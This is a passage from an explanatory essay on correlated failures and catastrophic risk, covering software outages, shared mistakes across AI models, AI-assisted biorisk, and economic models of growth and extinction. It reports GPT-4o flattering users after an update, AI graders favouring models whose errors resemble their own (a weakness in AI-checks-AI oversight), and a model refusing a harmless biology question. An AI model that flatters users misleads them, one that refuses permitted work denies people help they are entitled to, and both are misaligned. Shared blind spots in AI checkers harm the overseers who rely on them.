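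The outage is good evidence that many systems can fail at once, but poor evidence for collapse. Airport staff could still write boarding passes by hand, and CrowdStrike had an incentive to repair the weakness after the outage exposed it. Manheim's argument is more worrying for systems whose older alternatives no longer exist. If an electronic record is the only copy, nurses cannot look up a patient's allergies on paper. Manheim wants funders to favour technologies that make systems more resilient, whereas Bostrom's remedy of watching people for bad intentions would not help with an accident like this one.

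### Rarer failures that reach further

Progress writers can answer that shared systems work nearly all the time, and that the separate systems they replaced also failed. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, and around 300 of them report an interruption on an ordinary working day. On 19 July 2024 the number rose to 700, but it had passed 1,000 in some earlier outages. However, companies rated 39% of the interruptions on 19 July critical, compared with 18% on a normal day.

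Suppose that 1,000 hospitals can either run separate computer systems or share one that is more reliable.

| Invented figures for 1,000 hospitals over ten years | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, each lasting a day | One a year at each hospital | One in ten years, at all of them |
| Hospital-days lost | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hospitals down on the worst day | About 10 | 1,000 |

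Hospitals lose a tenth as many days with the shared system, but it is still the worse choice if a lost day does more than ten times as much harm when all the other hospitals are down too. That could be true of emergency care, because ambulances would have nowhere else to go, but it is unlikely to be true of billing. Nobody has collected the figures needed to make this comparison for real hospitals.

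The comparison should also include the protection that Falcon provides. Attacks that force a hospital to work without its computers disrupt it for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Even if the 19 July outage disrupted each affected hospital for a full day on average, security software would offset that by preventing one such attack for every 24 hospitals affected.

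CrowdStrike fixed the specific faults within eight days by adding a check that counts the pieces of data when engineers build the program, and another that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. The company now tests every field with specific values, lets customers decide when to receive new rules, and has hired two outside companies to review its code. Microsoft said it would encourage security companies to rely less on the kernel, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024).

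Other companies may not have learned the same lesson. On 18 November 2025, sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, a fault at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable, along with ChatGPT. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. By its own account, a change to a database had doubled the size of a file that one of its security features used to recognize automated visitors. Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare sent the file everywhere at once. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software crashed on machines throughout the network. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours.

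Some failures spread from one part to the next instead of starting everywhere at once. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. The Spanish government's investigation found that the voltage had risen too high and that the grid had too little capacity to bring it down. Power plants then disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect. The grid's connections also helped it recover. France and Morocco supplied power for the restart, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning.

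### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about three-fifths of the world's cloud computing. An outage at any of these companies can stop thousands of products. A bad update can also change a model's behavior for all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not measured flattery, much as CrowdStrike's tests had not used the 21st field. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

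Customers can protect themselves against an outage by keeping a second company's model ready, but this helps less against wrong answers if both models make the same mistakes. Manheim cites Spectre, a family of security flaws in computer processors, as a precedent. It affected chips from rival manufacturers because they all used the same technique to speed up calculations.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agreed when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models that each answered 14,042 questions, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models,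 even when different companies had made them.

Random picking is a low standard for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract careful people too. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often each pair would agree on a wrong answer by chance. They also measured how alike two models' writing was by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, after allowing for character frequency. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most alike pairs scored 0.167 and the least alike 0.086. Choosing unlike models roughly halved the agreement beyond chance but did not eliminate it.

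Shared mistakes also appear in software that AI writes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students had each written the same missile-launch program without consulting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two of them failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always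 the same.

Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. The experiment used a single task, so the size of the gain may differ for other software.

If the errors of N forecasters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, together they are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model are then worth only 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from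 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. These correlations do not prove that the models share a defect, because a surprising event makes all good forecasters wrong in the same direction. The studies would be more informative if they compared the models with a group of people.

Employers face a similar problem when they use AI to choose between applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that each employer can gain by adopting the most accurate scoring program, yet employers as a group can end up worse off than if they had used less accurate but independent judgments. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer had chosen at random,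 only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used an AI model picked at random from the set studied, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and good judges would all have rejected them too.

Shared mistakes matter most when developers use one AI model to check another, because the checker is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One grader marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a rival's model that did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions.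 The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file after 78 minutes because the computer crashes were obvious. When several AI models give the same wrong answer, nothing crashes, and their agreement may make people trust the answer more. Companies can test a second model for shared mistakes before relying on it as a backup, but they need questions whose correct answers they already know. Such questions are hardest to find for work that people can no longer check themselves.

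## Vaccines and engineered pandemics

CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped so many computers because they all ran the same program. Similarly, a new virus can spread through most of humanity because almost nobody is immune to it. Vaccines provide immunity, but the knowledge behind them could also help someone make a disease worse. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".

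### What vaccines have prevented

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that a mild cowpox infection protected people against smallpox, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. A 2024 study led by the WHO estimated that childhood vaccination had saved 154 million lives in fifty years, about 60% of them from measles.

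Covid-19 vaccines arrived much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. Britain began vaccinating the public with a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 8 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

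The speed depended on earlier work not aimed at Covid-19, including fifteen years of research on messenger RNA and studies of two related viruses. This is good evidence for Wildavsky's view that general knowledge protects people against surprises. Scientists also turned to Covid-19 quickly. About 5% of academic papers published after May 2020 were about it, and Clancy cites evidence that companies and universities started more clinical trials than one would expect from past diseases, given the size of the threat.

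Estimates of the lives saved differ widely. Researchers at Imperial College London put the number at 19.8 million in the first year of vaccination. They assumed people would have mixed just as much without vaccines, which probably makes the figure too high. In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues estimated 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024. At their 2010s rate, natural disasters would take 55 years to kill even that many people.

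### Why a pathogen can outrun a vaccine

Nearly everyone who died of Covid-19 died after Moderna had designed its vaccine. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Companies needed most of 2020 to test their vaccines and build up production, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines to be ready within 100 days of sequencing a new pathogen. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every four days. In 100 days it doubles 25 times, which is enough to infect more than 3 billion people if nothing slows it down. If people slow the spread so that infections double every eight days, the total after 100 days is about 580,000. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 would be too late for most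 of the people who needed it in the first case, but not in the second.

Some pathogens are also harder to vaccinate against. Scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for about forty years without success. The Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus appeared less than a year after the first public vaccinations and infected many vaccinated people, though the vaccines still gave good protection against severe illness. These difficulties arose naturally, and a deliberate attacker would have no reason to choose a disease for which defenders had prepared.

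### Laboratory accidents, weapons programmes and cheaper DNA

The last person to die of smallpox caught it in 1978 in Birmingham, England, where she worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the SARS virus in their laboratories in 2003 and 2004, after health workers had stopped the original epidemic. A history of such leaks in the medical journal *BMJ* describes them as "not uncommon". Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

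Governments have built biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Terrorists have done much less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and his material from defensive research.

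David Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that attacks are rare because most people don't want to commit them, and the few who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will remove this protection by giving expertise to malicious people of ordinary ability.

Materials have already become a weaker barrier. Companies that make DNA to order charged around $10 per letter of genetic code in about 2000 and now charge less than ten cents. Researchers routinely use such DNA to study diseases and develop treatments. Scientists also used it to make poliovirus in 2002 and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017, so eradication no longer guarantees that a virus is gone for good. Stewart argues that expertise is now the main obstacle.

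### Clancy's estimate of when faster science stops paying

Matt Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that he first thought faster science was obviously good. He then tried to find out how dangerous new biology would have to be for faster science to be bad overall. He assumes that small groups will eventually be able to cause engineered pandemics, and he calls the period after that the "time of perils". Faster science brings better medicine and higher incomes sooner, but it also brings this period forward.

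He starts with a parent who can halt science for one year, which would delay the time of perils by a year. Without the delay, it begins on the day her child is born, and from then on everyone has an extra chance d of dying from an engineered pandemic each year. The delay would spare the child one year of this risk. If the child died in that year, the grandchild would never be born, so the expected loss from the year of science is 2d lifetimes.

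Only the grandchild benefits, because discoveries take decades to reach most people. Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. He measures well-being by the logarithm of income, on a scale where a healthy year of life is worth 2, so the higher income is worth 0.0025/2, or 0.125% of a lifetime. Worldwide life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been growing by about 0.34 years a year. Clancy credits science with 56% of that growth, which adds another 0.26% of a lifetime.

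Science is worth continuing if 2d is less than 0.386%, the sum of the two gains, so the break-even risk is about 0.2% a year.

Clancy's full model adds up the well-being of everyone alive now and in the future, with and without a one-year pause. He assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide, whereas an engineered virus would cross borders within weeks or months. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, for example through AI, that past trends are no longer useful for prediction. In his preferred version, medical progress slows as people live longer, and the break-even risk is 0.13% a year. That is more than 10 million extra deaths a year, roughly the toll of Covid-19 in 2021.

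Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's 169 participants considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. Clancy used the answers of up to 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 experts on biological risk. From these he inferred that the time of perils would begin around 2037 or 2038.

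| Clancy's estimates for the time of perils | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra deaths per year at today's population | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 | 48 |
| Chance of human extinction, per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
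| Years of today's total well-being that the later future must be worth before faster science stops paying | 19,000 | 95 |

Without a time of perils, the value in the third row would be 69. The experts' forecast lowers the value of science by almost a third, but even the risk of death they forecast is less than a third of the break-even level. This result barely changes if the danger starts next year instead of in fifteen years.

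Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy whatever humanity might have achieved later. If the superforecasters' estimates are right, only someone who puts an enormous value on the distant future should want slower science. If the experts' estimates are right, anyone who thinks the future is worth more than about a century of life as it is now should want slower science, and most people probably value the future that highly.

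Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. The participants who best predicted what others would say also gave lower risks of extinction. Those most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that something like an asteroid or a volcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while those least worried gave 0.01%, which suggests that some people are pessimistic about everything. Clancy also notes that experts had earlier forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and only one happened. This last comparison is very weak evidence, because one attack or none would happen about a quarter of the time even if 2.75 were the right average.

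He gives the experts a one-in-four chance of being right. If they are, he sees an even chance that scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, in which case a pause would delay nothing. He also sees an even chance that faster science would produce defences soon enough to lower the risk. This leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is a mistake.

Clancy declines to multiply that 6% by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models so far from experience. The loss could be large enough to outweigh the gains in the other 94%. But his numbers also imply another 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science reduces the risk of extinction, and nobody has shown which of the two effects is larger. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with most of the effort going to the first.

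The experts made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the dangerous knowledge is already published and AI makes it usable, slowing academic biology would achieve little, and the pace of AI progress would matter more.

### Whether AI gives novices the missing skill

AI systems do very well on written biology questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biological security. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

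The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about solving problems in experiments with viruses. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices using AI and 55 to 61% for the latest models alone.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that laboratory work is different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. One group could search the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The people who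 judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with slight harm, no effect or a substantial boost.

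AI seemed to help somewhat. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. But heavier users did no better than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in the participants' conversations with the chatbots, which had often given wrong advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers are already correcting that fault, and such advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*,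 also warn against relying on inexperience as a defence. Both teams work on preventing biological attacks, so they have reason to look for weaknesses in reassuring results, but the transcripts do contain the wrong answers.

Even recent models struggle with research judgment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose the next experiment.

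In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards before the evidence was settled, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the companies' own judgments, and no published randomized laboratory trial has tested them with 2026 models.

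Some forecasters have tried to estimate risk from models' test scores. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate of 46 experts was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Models have since reached that level on the test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers and estimates that their yearly chance of causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

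Clancy's break-even figure is almost 900 times those 12,000 deaths, although he calculated it for science in general. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would reach that figure only if the average epidemic killed about 880 million people, or 11% of humanity.

### Which way the balance points

For ordinary deaths, the benefits of advances in biology far outweigh the expected harms. Vaccines have saved millions of lives every year for decades, and even the pessimistic forecasts of new deaths fall well short of Clancy's break-even level. The evidence doesn't settle whether the benefits also outweigh the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. That evidence consists mainly of forecasts, and the most important ones come from 14 people. Research on AI since 2022 makes the danger look somewhat greater, but nobody can measure by how much.

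War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher who works on AI and on how viruses jump between species, takes a middle position. It argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch, so the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. If AI can soon produce quite unfamiliar viruses, defences that work against only one disease will lose much of their value.

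AI may strengthen the defence too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends using it to monitor disease, diagnose infections, develop treatments and check DNA orders. Britain has opened an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the presenter describes AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors might one day use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections, but she presents them as a warning.

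Designing a vaccine took two days in 2020, so faster design would not have helped much. AI would save more time if it shortened trials or manufacturing, or helped scientists develop vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak. In 2022, South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine that researchers had designed on a computer, mostly with older methods. By then, most South Koreans had already received other Covid-19 vaccines.

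Earlier detection has a similar limit, because governments may be slow to act on a warning. The Canadian company BlueDot, which uses AI to scan news reports, warned its customers about the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. ProMED, a network run by human experts, had published a warning the day before. The WHO declared an international emergency a month later, and many governments waited until March to act. Testing wastewater can reveal an infection before doctors notice it, which is more useful for a disease that spreads for a long time without symptoms.

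### Defences that would shift the balance

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order and customer for signs of danger. Most already do, but Stewart reports that membership of their association is voluntary, that rules differ between countries, and that false alarms require expensive human review. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire.

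The experts who put the risk at 1.5% thought that mandatory screening and stronger safeguards on AI models would together bring it down to 0.4%, close to where it started. This is a guess about a policy nobody has fully tried, but it suggests that most of the added danger is avoidable at modest cost.

Safeguards on AI models are harder to rely on by themselves. In September 2026 a researcher asked several models about a method for preparing patient samples. His article *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered. A molecular biologist rated the best open-weight answers above the one from Opus 5. This was one harmless question, but it shows how a company's restrictions can hinder legitimate work without keeping the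 knowledge out of reach. Screening DNA orders works the same way whichever model a customer has used.

Cleaner air and better masks would help against almost any airborne disease, including a new one. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, blocking more than 60% of transmission makes the outbreak shrink. Three measures that each blocked 30% would be enough if their effects multiply, because together they would cut 2.5 to about 0.86.

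Real measures vary widely in how well they work. In a trial across about 600 Bangladeshi villages, promoting masks raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. An Italian study of more than 10,000 classrooms linked mechanical ventilation to at least 74% fewer infections, but schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways. Good respirators protect the wearer much better than the cloth and surgical masks used in the Bangladeshi trial.

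Governments can buy respirators and improve ventilation years before an outbreak, but they cannot stockpile a vaccine against an unknown virus. In early 2020, hospitals in many countries ran short of masks within weeks because governments and hospitals around the world were trying to buy them at the same time. Respirators stockpiled for nurses, power workers and food suppliers would help keep essential services running during the months before a vaccine arrives.

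## Economic models of growth and catastrophic risk

Clancy asked whether one more year of science is worth the danger it brings forward. Other economists ask how faster growth changes humanity's chance of survival. To model this, they have to specify how wealth, technology and danger are connected. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

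### How small yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the catastrophe would end civilization, the chance of surviving a given period is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly hazard rates and e is about 2.718. At a constant rate of 0.2% a year, H is 2 after 1,000 years, and the chance of survival is 13.5%. After 5,000 years it is about one in 22,000. If the rate never falls, H grows without limit and the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

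Civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its yearly hazard rates add up to a finite total. If the rate starts at 0.2% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the total never exceeds 0.1, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90%. But a falling rate does not guarantee a finite total. If the rate is 1% in year 100, 0.5% in year 200 and 0.25% in year 400, and keeps halving whenever the elapsed time doubles, the total grows without limit.

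Estimates of the present rate are educated guesses. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of climate policy. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, which is about 0.18% a year if the risk is spread evenly.

### The case for moving quickly

In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model around this reasoning. He suggested that people may be living in a uniquely dangerous period, able to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. He later reworked the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

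*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. A society passes through each level once, and the longer it stays there, the more risk it accumulates. Fifty years at a hazard rate of 0.2% a year gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and 25 years gives 4.9%. Moving faster may raise the hazard rate for a while, because dangerous inventions arrive sooner, but it still lowers the total risk.

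Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

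The argument requires every technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of progress in other fields, and divide the hazard rate by (1 + t)² after t years. If dangerous technology multiplies the rate by the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is finite and catastrophe is not certain. If dangerous technology speeds up and multiplies the rate by (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This could happen with AI if automated research sped up the building of new systems but people still needed years to understand them.

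### Why richer societies would buy more safety

The model so far gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. If A is the most that people could consume with existing technology and x is the fraction they do consume, then

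hazard rate = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how fast danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. In their numerical example α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their old consumption and devote all the gains to safety, x falls to a half and the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2 × (1/2)², so it halves.

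This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise a society could not lower the hazard rate even by spending every gain on safety, and it could survive only by giving up consumption altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also require β to be greater than 1, so that the first sacrifices reduce the hazard most. When β is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up a second tenth removes another 17%.

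How much consumption the planner gives up for safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar is divided by 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. Poor people need the dollar, so at first the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich, an extra dollar matters little and their lives are worth more to them, so the planner gives up more and more. The hazard rate peaks and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Clancy calls the change in priorities a "pivot to safety".

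In this model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. The hazard rate then eventually falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power 1 − γ, so if γ is 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the rate. If γ is 1, the rate halves only when the elapsed time doubles, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is less than 1, the rate settles at a constant level and the catastrophe eventually happens.

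Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, and choose the other numbers so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% today. The hazard rate then rises for about 25 years before falling, and civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A permanent slowdown could be fatal even if technology never stopped improving. With their numbers, civilization could not survive indefinitely if technology grew more slowly than the fifth power of time, which means growing 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles.

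The long-run decline is slow, about 0.4% a year, and it requires people to consume a share of possible output that shrinks by about 1.2% a year. A century after the turning point, they would be giving up at least two-thirds of what they could consume. No society has given up anything like that much for safety in peacetime. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fairly reply that this leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters, but the gap is still enormous.

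Their own example also suggests that targeted safety work is a good alternative to speed. Leaping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard rate for the next 18 years would raise it by about the same amount without changing growth.

The philosopher David Thorstad was not persuaded by the 2020 version, according to the EA Forum's *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. He objected, among other things, that Aschenbrenner had tied danger to consumption, although the worst threats come from new technology. The 2024 version ties danger to technology instead, but the exact form of the equation is still a guess. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) tried a hazard rate that rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, a much slower rise than Aschenbrenner had assumed. They still found that the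 danger from advanced AI was serious.

### Risk per year and risk per invention

Nuclear arsenals are dangerous for as long as they exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, and people can reduce it by passing quickly through the dangerous period. Transition risk comes from the act of trying something new, such as running a laboratory experiment that might go wrong or drawing from Bostrom's urn. Ten inventions that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe give a total risk of 9.6%, whether people make them in ten years or a hundred. Stopping after five would cut the total to 4.9%, so the important decision is whether to make the next invention at all.

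Speed could matter if inventions interact. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a number, ζ (zeta), for how strongly the hazard rate responds to the pace of invention. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time the inventions take, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the total stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before the next, doubling the pace raises the total risk for the ten inventions from 9.6% to about 13%. If ζ is 0.5, the total risk falls to about 7%.

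The case for acceleration is stronger when a planner is already buying safety. A brief acceleration then lowers total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the values in the example, because a single sacrifice can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses works this way, whereas protective equipment must be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates this advantage.

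In the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes their explanation that if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, some speeds are too fast, but the safest speed is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The newsletter concludes that where danger exists "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". That doesn't follow, because the safest speed could be positive and still be slower than today's.

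### How much extinction risk would AI be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes them rich but might kill them all. In his simplest example, he assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and that each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

Another year of AI then adds 10% to everyone's consumption and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to continue. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. When a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected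 loss equals the gain and people should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from another year of AI use is 12% from the start, and people should stop using AI immediately whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Since experts disagree about the danger by far more than a factor of two, his model cannot determine how long people should use AI.

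Jones also considers a one-time gamble, in which extinction either happens when people first use the AI or never happens. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

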